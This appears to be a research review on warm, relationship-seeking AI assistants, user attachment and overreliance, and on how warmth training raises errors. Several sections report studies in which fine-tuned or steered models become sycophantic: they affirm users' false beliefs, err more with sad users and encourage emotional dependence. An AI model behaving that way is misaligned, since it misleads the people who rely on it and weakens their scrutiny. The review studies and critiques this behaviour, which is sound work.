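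A financial expert had already scored the stocks by how many of the investor's three preferences each one met. The researchers compared the participant's ranking with the expert's using Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. For four stocks without ties, it is:

ρ = 1 − (sum of d²) / 10

Here d is the difference between a stock's place in one ranking and its place in the other. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and swapping two neighbouring stocks gives 0.8. Random rankings average 0. The score measures how well people chose after talking to the adviser, so it tests the advice indirectly.

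For emotional trust, participants rated the statement "I feel content about relying on this advisor for my decisions" from 1 to 7. For trust in competence, they rated whether the adviser had good knowledge of the stock.

| | Conscientious adviser | Extroverted adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Average match with the expert's ranking, ρ | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Emotional trust, all participants | 5.04 | 5.15 |
| Emotional trust, where both advisers had understood the investor | 4.71 | 5.24 |
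| Trust in competence, all participants | 5.96 | 6.08 |
| Willingness to use the adviser, all participants | 4.89 | 5.46 |

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people trusted the extroverted adviser more although its guidance was worse. The evidence for both parts of this conclusion is weak. Among all participants, the difference in emotional trust was not significant (p = .600). It was significant only in the subgroup for whom both advisers had correctly identified at least half of the investor's preferences (p = .034). The averages for that subgroup are consistent with a size of only 17 people, and the researchers compared the advisers on seven ratings, so one significant result could easily be due to chance.

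A ranking of four stocks is a coarse measure of guidance. Random rankings have a standard deviation of 0.58, so with about 30 people, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 0.26 and 0.12 at least a third of the time.

The firmest result is that people were more willing to use the extroverted adviser (p = .005), though they did not think it knew more about the stocks. This suggests they preferred it for something other than its ability, which agrees with Hermann and Alberhasky's results. However, feeling content to rely on an adviser is not quite the same as feeling it cares.

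The personalities also changed what the advisers told people. The extroverted one used more positive words, while the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words. The researchers read the conversations and found that the extroverted adviser dwelt on a stock's attractions and passed over serious drawbacks. A user would have had to notice what was missing, which is harder than noticing a false statement because there is no claim to look up. In *The Decision to Verify*, by contrast, the warm and the neutral chatbot made the same claims.

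The other half of the participants were similarly unable to judge an adviser's quality. They compared an adviser that had information about the investor's preferences with one that did not. The informed adviser led to better rankings on average (0.31 compared with 0.11), but participants rated both 5.69 for competence. When the informed adviser had misunderstood the investor, the match with the expert's ranking fell to −0.23, which is probably worse than its users would have done by ranking the stocks at random.

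### Attributing intelligence and attributing feelings

Some people think ChatGPT can plan and reason, and fewer think it can feel happy or afraid. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) examines which of these beliefs is associated with taking ChatGPT's advice. In the study, 410 American adults rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness, on ten abilities related to intelligence, such as memory and planning, and on ten feelings, such as happiness, guilt and resentment. The average ratings were 59 for intelligence and 12 for feelings.

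In a separate task, participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change it. The choices actually came from people who had done the task earlier, and were right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants. When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time.

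People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often. Among those who attributed almost no feelings to it, people who rated its intelligence ten points higher took its advice about three percentage points more often. People who attributed more feelings to ChatGPT took its advice somewhat less often. This link was weaker (p = .042), though the researchers' Bayesian analysis supported it. The correlation between attributing consciousness to ChatGPT and taking its advice was −0.10, with strong evidence against a positive correlation.

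Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people see an AI with emotions as volatile or biased, and therefore as a poor source of facts. On this account, cognitive trust leads people to accept advice, at least on questions about populations.

This need not contradict the experiments with partners. Believing that an AI can have feelings is different from feeling that it cares about you. None of the ten feelings on the list was concern for the user, and some, such as resentment, would worry anyone who attributed them to an adviser. The tasks also differed. Whether an adviser has your interests at heart matters much more when it tells you where to put your inheritance than when it names the larger of two countries. Colombatto and colleagues expect feelings to matter more for advice about relationships or mental health, subjects an attached user may well bring to an assistant.

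People's reported trust was again a poor guide to their behavior. Those who thought ChatGPT was more conscious reported trusting it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not take its advice more often.

Taking the advice was not necessarily a mistake in this task. Participants' accuracy was 62.7% before they saw the advice and 63.1% after, so roughly half of their switches were from a wrong answer to a right one and half were the reverse. They had no feedback to help them tell these cases apart, and those who happened to receive more accurate advice did not follow it more.

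Colombatto and colleagues only measured people's beliefs, so something else about the believers could explain the results. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed people's beliefs. They randomly assigned people to watch either no video or a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In two experiments, with 470 and 604 participants, those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to language models.

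In the second experiment, participants also answered eight factual questions with the help of an invented model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. People who had seen the companion video gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for people who had seen no video. The difference was not significant. A short video could make people credit an AI with more of a mind without making them noticeably more likely to accept its answers.

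The machine video had a more useful effect, making people more cautious when Theta's explanation contradicted itself. Those who had watched it agreed with Theta's answer 57% of the time in such cases, compared with 62% across all groups. This caution could not help them find wrong answers in the experiment, because Chen and colleagues had made contradictory explanations equally common for right and wrong ones, but outside the laboratory a contradiction is usually a good reason to check an answer.

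Another result from Colombatto and colleagues is more relevant to attachment. People who more often used social AI apps, such as Replika, attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but took its advice less often, by about 2.3 percentage points for each step on an eight-step scale of how often they used the apps. If intimacy with one AI made people more credulous towards AI in general, they should have taken ChatGPT's advice more often. But frequent use is not the same as attachment, and these people were judging ChatGPT rather than their own AI companion.

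## Trials that followed users over days and weeks

Most experiments with AI advisers last a single session, which is too short for a bond to form. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, cite about a week of regular contact as enough to form a relationship. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) suggests it takes longer. People who already had AI companions spent a month talking to a generic "Study Bot" not designed for companionship. From the third week on, their responses to the bot resembled their responses to their own companions. Their views of their own companions also strongly predicted their views of the bot, so they may have transferred part of an existing bond to it.

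Three larger trials lasted between five days and four weeks. In one, researchers varied how strongly an assistant encouraged users to bond with it, and in another they tested whether people accepted bad suggestions. No published trial appears to have measured how encouraging a bond affects people's acceptance of bad suggestions.

### Adjusting how much a model seeks a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare several versions of one model that were relationship-seeking to different degrees. They counted two kinds of behaviour as relationship-seeking. One was human-like cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. The other was relationship-building, such as the model gradually disclosing more about itself and showing personal interest in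 the user.

To produce the versions, they used a steering vector. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and revises these lists layer by layer before it produces a reply. A steering vector is a fixed list of the same length that researchers add to the model's own numbers partway through. Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and intervened at layer 31:

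h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's own list, v is the steering vector, and λ sets how much of the vector is added. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1 the researchers add one copy of the vector, which makes the model more relationship-seeking. At λ = −1 they subtract one copy, which makes it colder and more formal.

To find the steering vector v, they collected about 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They trained v so that adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more probable relative to the relationship-avoiding one, and subtracting it made it less so.

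The researchers steered the model toward a friendly or formal style rather than instructing it, which would have been simpler, because users can talk a model out of its instructions. They tested this with simulated users who asked the model halfway through a conversation to change its style, for instance to act more like a tool. On a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, the steered model moved by less than 0.25 points, while models that had only received instructions moved by about four. This stability is very important in a four-week trial, because some participants would surely have asked for a different style.

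A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose and that its replies stayed coherent. On most tests of knowledge and reasoning, scores stayed within 2–5% of normal at the λ values used in the trial. However, the model's average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial only used values between −1 and 1, but the relationship-seeking versions probably still agreed with people more. Any effect on users could therefore come from the model's friendly manner, its agreement with them, or both.

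### Four weeks with one of five versions

In spring 2025, Kirk and colleagues recruited a sample of 2,028 British adults that matched the census on age, gender and race. They randomly assigned each person to a version of the model with one of five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people per version. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half debated government policy. For half of the participants, the model also had a memory of earlier conversations. About 90% took part until the last day, and dropout rates were similar across groups.

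Participants rated the model after every conversation and answered questions about their relationship with it every Friday. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones, averaged over the month. All scales ran from 0 to 100, and the p-values are adjusted for the number of tests.

| Measure | Difference in points | p |
|---|---|---|
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | < .001 |
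| Perceived understanding | +10.3 | < .001 |
| How engaging | +7.4 | < .001 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | < .001 |
| How likeable | +5.4 | < .001 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | .042 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | .040 |
| How helpful | +0.2 | .834 |

Separation distress is the trial's closest measure of attachment. Each Friday, participants rated a single statement about how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. By Ainsworth's criteria, sadness at parting is only one sign of a bond. The trial did not test whether another assistant could have replaced the model, or whether people turned to the model when they were frightened or ill.

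So as not to rely only on self-reports, the researchers ended the trial by telling participants that the servers would shut down and offering them a last conversation to say goodbye. Staying took extra time and earned participants nothing more, since their wage was fixed, yet 44% stayed. Those who stayed had reported much more separation distress than those who left (65.6 compared with 35.9). However, relationship-seeking versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some may have stayed out of politeness or curiosity.

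People in this trial missed the relationship-seeking versions of the assistant more and saw them more as friends, but did not find them more helpful. The true difference in helpfulness probably lies between −1.9 and +2.3 points. The helpfulness result matters most for the question of scrutiny, since people may both grow fond of an assistant and accept its answers simply because it has been useful. Developers can strengthen a bond without making the assistant seem more helpful, so future experiments can separate the effect of the bond from that of usefulness.

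More relationship-seeking did not always produce more attachment. The version at λ = 0.5 produced the most engagement, attachment, friendship and desire for future AI companionship, while the version at λ = 1 put some people off. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. They also had a language model grade 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their version would be at λ = 0.28. If that is right, general assistants were already fairly close to the setting with the largest effects, even though they weren't marketed as companions.

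### Reliance in the four-week trial

The reliance score, which rose by 2.7 points, combines ratings of two statements. Participants rated how much they wished they could talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions, and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice that week. The first is closer to longing than to acting on advice, so the increase alone does not show that reliance links a bond to weaker scrutiny.

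Answers to the two statements were fairly closely correlated (0.69), but a rise in only one of them could still raise the average. For example, a 5.4-point rise in the wish to talk, with no change in acting on advice, would produce the whole difference.

Even the second statement is not about errors. Someone who follows a chatbot's suggestion to take a walk before work has relied on it, probably to her benefit. To measure overreliance, the researchers would have had to know which advice was wrong. They would also have had to record what people did, since participants' opinions of an adviser have repeatedly failed to predict whether they follow its advice.

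The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the model's manner did. People who discussed emotional and personal topics scored 8.6 points higher than those who debated policy. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because someone who talks about sleeping badly gets advice she can act on that evening, while a debate about tax policy gives her little to do. But the result also suggests that attached users may rely on an assistant more because of what they ask it about.

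Kirk and colleagues collected data on influence. Every week, participants talked with the model about moral dilemmas, about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, and about whether they wanted to continue in the study. The researchers reserved these results for a separate paper. These results could show whether people yield more to an assistant that seeks a relationship, but not whether they miss more errors, because there is no wrong amount to give to charity.

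### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing overreliance. The team at Google DeepMind studied personalisation, or adapting an assistant's replies to stored information about the user. They expected that users might feel closer to an assistant that remembered, for example, their sister and her new job, and might be less critical of its suggestions.

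In one trial, 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships with other people for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The topics included setting boundaries, handling old hurts and planning a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the chatbot. The control version started afresh each day. The memory version received summaries of the earlier conversations. The survey version received a description of the participant that another AI model had written from their answers to a long questionnaire, which covered topics such as personality, politics, health and hobbies.

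After each session, participants chose one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to the chatbot. Each picture had two circles, one for the participant and one for the chatbot, and the circles overlapped more from one picture to the next. Psychologists developed this scale, called "Inclusion of Other in Self", for human relationships.

Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth, at about the same rate in all three groups. Averaged over the week, it was 4.16 with the control version, 4.18 with the memory version and 4.22 with the survey version, with no significant differences. Participants noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer. Kirk and colleagues had similarly found that memory shifted people's view of the AI towards "friend" by only 3 points and had no detectable effect on how much they liked it.

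Participants in every group also rated the chatbot as more competent and useful as the five days went on. This makes the growth in closeness hard to interpret, since people may have felt closer to the chatbot because it seemed good at its job. No group spent the week without a chatbot, so some of the rise could also come from answering the same questions five times.

### Impossible uses for a paperclip

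On the fifth day, participants did a task that appeared to test their creativity. They had to list up to 20 physically possible uses for a paperclip. They believed they would earn 10 cents for each valid use, plus $2 if every use on their list was valid, but everyone received the full amount. Anyone who ran out of ideas could open a window with suggestions from an AI assistant and copy as many as they liked.

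The researchers had written all 20 suggestions in advance. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, marking a page in a book or hanging up holiday ornaments. The other ten were supposed to be impossible, such as slicing bread, serving as a doorstop or extending a wifi signal. Akbulut and colleagues defined overreliance as the number of impossible suggestions a participant submitted.

The task has several strengths. Every participant saw the same suggestions, so no version could produce more errors than another. Participants had money at stake, and the researchers recorded what they did instead of asking how much they trusted the assistant. Most people also know enough about paperclips to spot a bad suggestion if they think about it, so the task tests attention and willingness to object more than expert knowledge.

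Compared with the control group, people who had used the memory version accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions on average, and those who had used the survey version accepted 0.17 more. Neither difference was significant, and the data are hard to reconcile with an increase of more than about half a suggestion out of ten in either group.

In an unplanned exploratory analysis, people in the memory group accepted 0.48 more plausible suggestions than the control group (p = .027). Memory may lead people to take more good advice without taking more bad advice, which would be an improvement, but the data are also compatible with memory making people readier to accept any suggestion.

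For example, suppose the control group accepts five of the ten plausible suggestions and two of the ten impossible ones. If the memory group were more willing to accept suggestions but no better at judging them, a rise of 0.48 among the plausible ones would go with a rise of about 0.35 among the impossible ones. The measured rise was 0.12, but the true figure could be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.51, which includes 0.35. The p-value is also not adjusted for the many other comparisons in the study, so the increase itself may be due to chance.

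Some of the impossible suggestions are open to dispute. A magnetised paperclip can serve as a compass needle, and people who pick locks as a hobby might object to classing "picking a deadbolt lock" as impossible. A participant who accepted such a suggestion because they knew it could work would have counted as over-reliant. Such cases should be equally common in all three groups, so they don't create a false difference, but they would make a real one harder to see.

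More importantly, the experiment could not test whether feeling close to an assistant makes people careless, because closeness did not differ between the three groups. Akbulut and colleagues found that the groups were equally careless, but groups that feel equally close should be equally careless whether or not closeness has an effect.

Participants' closeness to the chatbot changed over time, but they did the paperclip task only once, at the end. If they had also done a similar task on the first day, the researchers could have seen whether people accepted more impossible suggestions as they grew closer to the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues also do not report whether the participants who felt closest accepted the most impossible suggestions. Such a correlation would not have shown that closeness caused the acceptance, but it would have been some initial evidence.

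It is also unclear how far any bond with the chatbot would have carried over to the task. Participants had talked with the chatbot about friends, partners and family for five days, but the paperclip suggestions came from a window with a fixed list. The window did not converse or refer to anything they had told the chatbot, so they may have treated it as a different tool.

After five days, the study's participants felt more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert such as a therapist. Those in the control and memory groups had also become less comfortable asking other people than they were at the start. Friends and experts might tell a user that her assistant's advice is poor, so if she consults them less, she loses a check on that advice even if she reads it as critically as before.

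Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found something similar with an assistant that often affirmed users' views. Over three weeks, participants became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Given a choice of response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood rather than because they thought its advice was better. Kirk and colleagues similarly distinguished an assistant's appeal from its helpfulness.

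### Trust and emotional dependence

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran another four-week trial, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The outcomes included loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot, which overlaps with attachment.

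People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more emotionally dependent on it (regression coefficient 0.13). Few other results connect trust with something like a bond over several weeks of use. But the researchers did not assign people to trust the chatbot, and they warn that such links are not causal. High trust is also not the same as accepting the chatbot's errors.

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially in people who used the chatbot heavily. People might therefore come to depend on an assistant that mostly helps them with practical matters, where its mistakes are often factual and they could check them. However, participants decided how long to use the chatbot each day, so heavy use may have been a result of dependence rather than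 a cause.

The engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. This seems to conflict with the effects Kirk and colleagues found, but making a voice livelier is a much narrower change than making a model disclose feelings and show personal interest in the user. Also, the participants who heard the neutral voice were still talking to ChatGPT, which is friendly by default.

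### Whether the effects grow or fade

A single session captures only a first impression, so its results could overstate or understate how a warm assistant affects someone who uses it every day. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some effects shrank over the month while others grew.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. Developers who train models on ratings of single conversations or answers, such as a thumbs-up, would therefore overestimate how much users enjoy relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

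Separation distress, on the other hand, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with more relationship-seeking versions. The researchers' statistical model estimated that the gap between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions widened by nearly 3 points between the first and fourth weeks. Most of the general rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Distress at an imminent loss is a sign of attachment, but the question also had a different meaning that week because both the conversations and the pay were about to end. Pay can't explain the gap between versions, since everyone earned the same.

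People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", terms from addiction research. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who talk to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The label "dependency" may be too strong for this pattern, because they counted any participant whose distress rose and whose liking fell, by any amount.

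The decline in feeling understood may be compatible with the growing closeness that Akbulut and colleagues observed, because the two studies covered different periods. Akbulut and colleagues' study ended after five days, while Kirk and colleagues first asked about the relationship at the end of the first week. People may feel closer to a chatbot for several days and then gradually find that it understands them less well than they had thought. The view of the AI as a friend fits this timing, as it had formed by the end of the first week and hardly changed afterwards.

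Reliance appears to have grown in some settings. The gap in reliance between people who discussed emotional topics and those who debated policy grew from 7.2 to 10.1 points over the month. In the five-day study, people said after each session whether they would act on the day's advice, and their agreement rose slightly from day to day. Agreement started lower in the two personalised groups, even though the memory version had nothing to remember on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues think the memory version's different instructions may have caused this, which would suggest that small changes in wording can affect how willing people say they are to take advice.

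Jones and colleagues saw little growth in reliance over five factual conversations, in which trust started high. People may begin more cautiously with personal advice because a chatbot lacks information about their family, which would leave more room for reliance to grow.

Nobody knows which of these patterns applies to how often users accept wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, which tested people in a single session, they agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. If they agreed because the warmth was pleasant, the effect should shrink as the novelty wears off, perhaps by as much as the gap in engagement did. If warmth works by creating a bond, the effect should grow, since a single session would have captured only the start of it. Measuring how often users accept errors in the first and fourth weeks would show which explanation is right.

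### The missing experiment

The tools for a direct test already exist. Kirk and colleagues showed how to strengthen users' bond with an assistant without changing how helpful it seems, and Akbulut and colleagues planted bad suggestions after a week of conversation. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) offers a more realistic way to plant errors. In that study, researchers inserted false information into a chatbot's replies while people worked on tasks such as writing, controlling what the errors were and where they appeared. People who rarely accepted the errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently once they had verified a reply, while those who often accepted them kept going back to the chatbot's replies.

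Hidden errors would suit a study of attachment, because they do not put people on their guard. The errors would also have to be the same for everyone, because a relationship-seeking model tends to be more sycophantic. If each version of the model wrote its own replies, users of the relationship-seeking version might accept more errors simply because they received more.

Researchers would need to separate the bond from the warm manner and long record of useful answers that come with it. They could have people use either a relationship-seeking or a relationship-avoiding assistant for a month. For the final tasks, half of each group would keep their assistant, and the other half would get an unfamiliar one with the same manner and accuracy. The figures below are invented and show how often each group might accept a wrong answer.

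| | Familiar assistant | Unfamiliar assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking | 62% | 55% |
| Relationship-avoiding | 53% | 50% |

Among people with an unfamiliar assistant, the warm manner adds 5 points. Familiarity adds 3 points when the assistant avoids a relationship and 7 when it seeks one. Neither manner nor familiarity alone explains this 4-point difference, which would be the best estimate of the bond's effect. The estimate would be cautious, because some people also grow attached to a reserved assistant.

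An experiment like this would need about 6,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting those 4 points, assuming that each participant saw six planted errors and that people who accepted one error were somewhat more likely to accept others (a correlation of 0.2). That is more than three times as many people as Kirk and colleagues recruited.

The true effect may also be smaller, because the relationship-seeking versions raised separation distress by only 6 points out of 100. If people with maximum distress accepted wrong answers 20 percentage points more often than people with none, a 6-point difference in distress would raise acceptance by only 1.2 percentage points. A trial could easily miss an effect that small, even if attachment strongly influenced the few people who feel it intensely.

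Studying people who are already attached to an assistant would therefore help. Researchers could plant harmless errors in replies from each participant's own assistant and from a matched alternative, in line with Khan and Blagrove's proposal for testing whether a bond is with one particular figure. Each person would serve as their own comparison, so the study could be much smaller. However, participants chose their assistant and know its strengths, so they may have good reason to believe it over an unfamiliar one.

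To distinguish such trust from attachment, the researchers could make both assistants get visibly worse and count how many errors attached users and others see before they start checking the advice. They should also record whether people press a "bad response" button, because someone who disregards a mistake without reporting it protects only herself.

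## Training a model to be warm: more errors for users to catch

In *The Decision to Verify*, the warm and neutral chatbots made the same mistakes, so any difference in the results came from the participants. Outside the laboratory, making an assistant warmer may also change what it gets wrong. If a warm assistant makes more errors, its users have to catch more of them to stay as safe as before.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, compared five language models before and after training them to sound warmer. They studied warmth, not attachment, and their experiments had no human users.

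### Rewriting conversations to sound caring

The researchers took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in the voice of the user's closest and most supportive friend, without changing any facts. They asked for empathy, reassurance and an informal style, but no emojis. They checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals.

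They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on the rewritten conversations, which means they trained the finished models further on a small set of examples. They measured warmth by calculating how much more likely a reply was to follow words such as "My friend said" than words such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

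Each model answered 500 trivia questions, 500 questions about common misconceptions, 500 medical questions and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in free text, as in an ordinary chat, and GPT-4o graded the answers. On a sample, GPT-4o agreed with one human grader 90% of the time and with another 86% of the time.

### How many more errors

Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The rise was 8.6 points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for disinformation and 4.9 for trivia. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task.

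Some of the new errors would be easy to miss. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary for the public, gives the example of a question about whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm model might say it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". Other errors were obvious. When the researchers asked for the deadliest war that did not involve the United States, the warm GPT-4o named the Second World War and added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

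In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) said that warmth makes chatbots up to 30% less accurate, which describes the worst cases rather than a typical one. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives results for each model. The largest drop was in Qwen-32b, whose accuracy fell from 77% to 49% when the user sounded sad and stated a false belief.

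The table shows how many percentage points warmth training added to each model's error rate. In the second and third columns, the researchers put a sad or an intimate remark before the question.

| | Question alone | User sounds sad | User expresses closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.2 |
| Llama-8b | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.0 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 11.5 |
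| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 8.3 |

The increase varied widely between models. On plain questions, Llama-8b's error rate barely changed, while Mistral-Small made nearly twice as many errors as before. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five, went from an error rate of 8.2% to 12.2%, a small rise in percentage points but about 50% more errors.

### Sad, admiring and mistaken users

When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original versions widened to 11.9 points overall. It widened in both Llama models and in Qwen-32b, but narrowed in GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. Where the gap does widen, it is likely to affect people who turn to an assistant for comfort, since they are often sad.

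Expressions of closeness, such as "You know the real me", did not significantly change the gap, which was 6.9 points. Expressions of admiration or deference narrowed it to 5.2 points. So a user's affectionate words alone don't seem to make a warm model less accurate. But one remark before a trivia question doesn't reproduce months of shared history, and the experiment did not test how closeness affects the user.

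The researchers also tested sycophancy by adding a false belief to the question, for example "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." On these questions, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', averaged over messages with and without personal remarks. These errors are particularly hard for users to catch, because someone who believes the wrong answer has little reason to doubt an assistant that confirms it.

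Closeness may matter more when the user also states a false belief. When users stated a false belief and nothing personal, the gap averaged 8.6 points over the five models. When they also expressed closeness, it averaged 11.1 points and was wider in every model. Other personal remarks also widened the gap, to about 10 points for happy or admiring ones and nearly 15 for sad ones. These averages come from the results for individual models in the earlier version of the study, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not test the differences between them.

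### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Most warm models did about as well as the originals. The main exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. But its errors on plain questions had hardly risen, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the pattern. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

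Warm models gave shorter answers, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, and shorter answers were wrong slightly more often. Each additional 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower, so the 143-character difference explains only about half a point of the warm models' higher error rate. After adjusting for length, their error rate was still 7.0 points higher.

The most informative control was training three of the models to be cold. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the same conversations in a concise, direct and unemotional style, and trained the models on those. Depending on the model and the type of question, the cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. If the conversations or the training procedure had caused the warm models' extra errors, the cold models should have shown a similar rise in errors.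 But concise answers may differ from warm ones in more than warmth, and the researchers did not train any model on the original conversations.

Instructing a model to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than training it to be warm. In the earlier version of the study, the instruction made Qwen-32b 4 points less accurate on plain questions and 9 points less accurate when the user stated a false belief, but it made Llama-70b 4 points more accurate on plain questions.

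In the steering experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking versions were also more sycophantic, consistent with the fine-tuning results. The experiment used neither rewritten conversations nor instructions.

### More errors and fewer objections

Warmth could harm users in two ways, by adding errors and by making people more likely to accept them. Suppose an assistant is wrong 20% of the time and its users accept half of its errors, so wrong answers mislead them on 10% of their questions. Suppose warmth training then raises the error rate by 7.4 points, to 27.4%, and a warm manner raises acceptance of errors to 67%, which *The Decision to Verify* estimates for one hypothetical user. Wrong answers would then mislead users on about 18% of their questions.

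| | Answers that are wrong | Errors accepted | Questions on which users are misled | Errors caught, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 20% | 50% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| More errors only | 27.4% | 50% | 13.7% | 13.7 |
| More acceptance only | 20% | 67% | 13.4% | 6.6 |
| Both | 27.4% | 67% | 18.4% | 9.0 |

The extra errors alone add 3.7 points, and the extra acceptance alone adds 3.4. Together they add 8.4, more than the sum of the two, because users also accept more of the new errors.

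The last column matters most to a company that relies on complaints. The warm assistant makes over a third more errors, but its users catch slightly fewer. If they report a fixed share of what they catch, complaints will fall a little, and the company could conclude that the assistant has improved.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. With the smaller average rise in acceptance, from 50% to 63%, users of the warm model would accept wrong answers to 17.3% of questions and catch 10.1 errors, about as many as before. Some experiments found no increase in acceptance, in which case only the second row applies. The calculation also assumes that the new errors are as easy to spot as the old ones. Users would catch fewer if many of the new errors confirm what they already believe, and more if many are as clumsy as the answer about the Second World War.

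Even with a more accurate assistant, the share of questions on which users are misled would double, from 4.1% to 8.2%, assuming GPT-4o's error rates on plain questions and the same rise in acceptance.

### Warmth or the training data

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues published the main challenge to these results in October 2026. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, they argue that the conversations used for training caused the damage, rather than the warm tone. Old ChatGPT conversations have little in common with exam questions, so a model trained on them may get worse at exams whatever its tone.

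To make the missing comparison, they collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models on the original replies, on warm rewrites, or on rewrites whose tone suited the topic. Training on the original replies often hurt performance at least as much as training on the warm ones. On the trivia, misconception and medical questions, the models lost an average of 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones.

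This shows that researchers need a neutral comparison, but it doesn't settle the matter. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and their training damaged basic skills that the earlier training had left intact. Their Llama-8b lost 14 points in mathematics after training on the original replies, whereas the Oxford study's warm Llama-8b lost 2. Damage that large could easily hide a smaller effect of tone. Their explanation also doesn't fit well with the results for the cold models, which were trained on the same kind of conversations and mostly did not get worse.

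The tests differed too. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of the medical and misconception questions, while the Oxford team asked for free-text answers. The Oxford team had also found that warmth had little effect on a multiple-choice knowledge test. A warm model may pick the right answer from a list but fail to give it in conversation. On the trivia questions, which were open-ended in both studies, two of the three models lost 4 points more with warm replies than with the original replies, though the third lost 9 points less.

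The rebuttal has almost no evidence about sycophancy. On the test that Shi and colleagues used, the three models resisted the user's opinion in only 4% to 6% of cases before any training, so they had little room to become more sycophantic.

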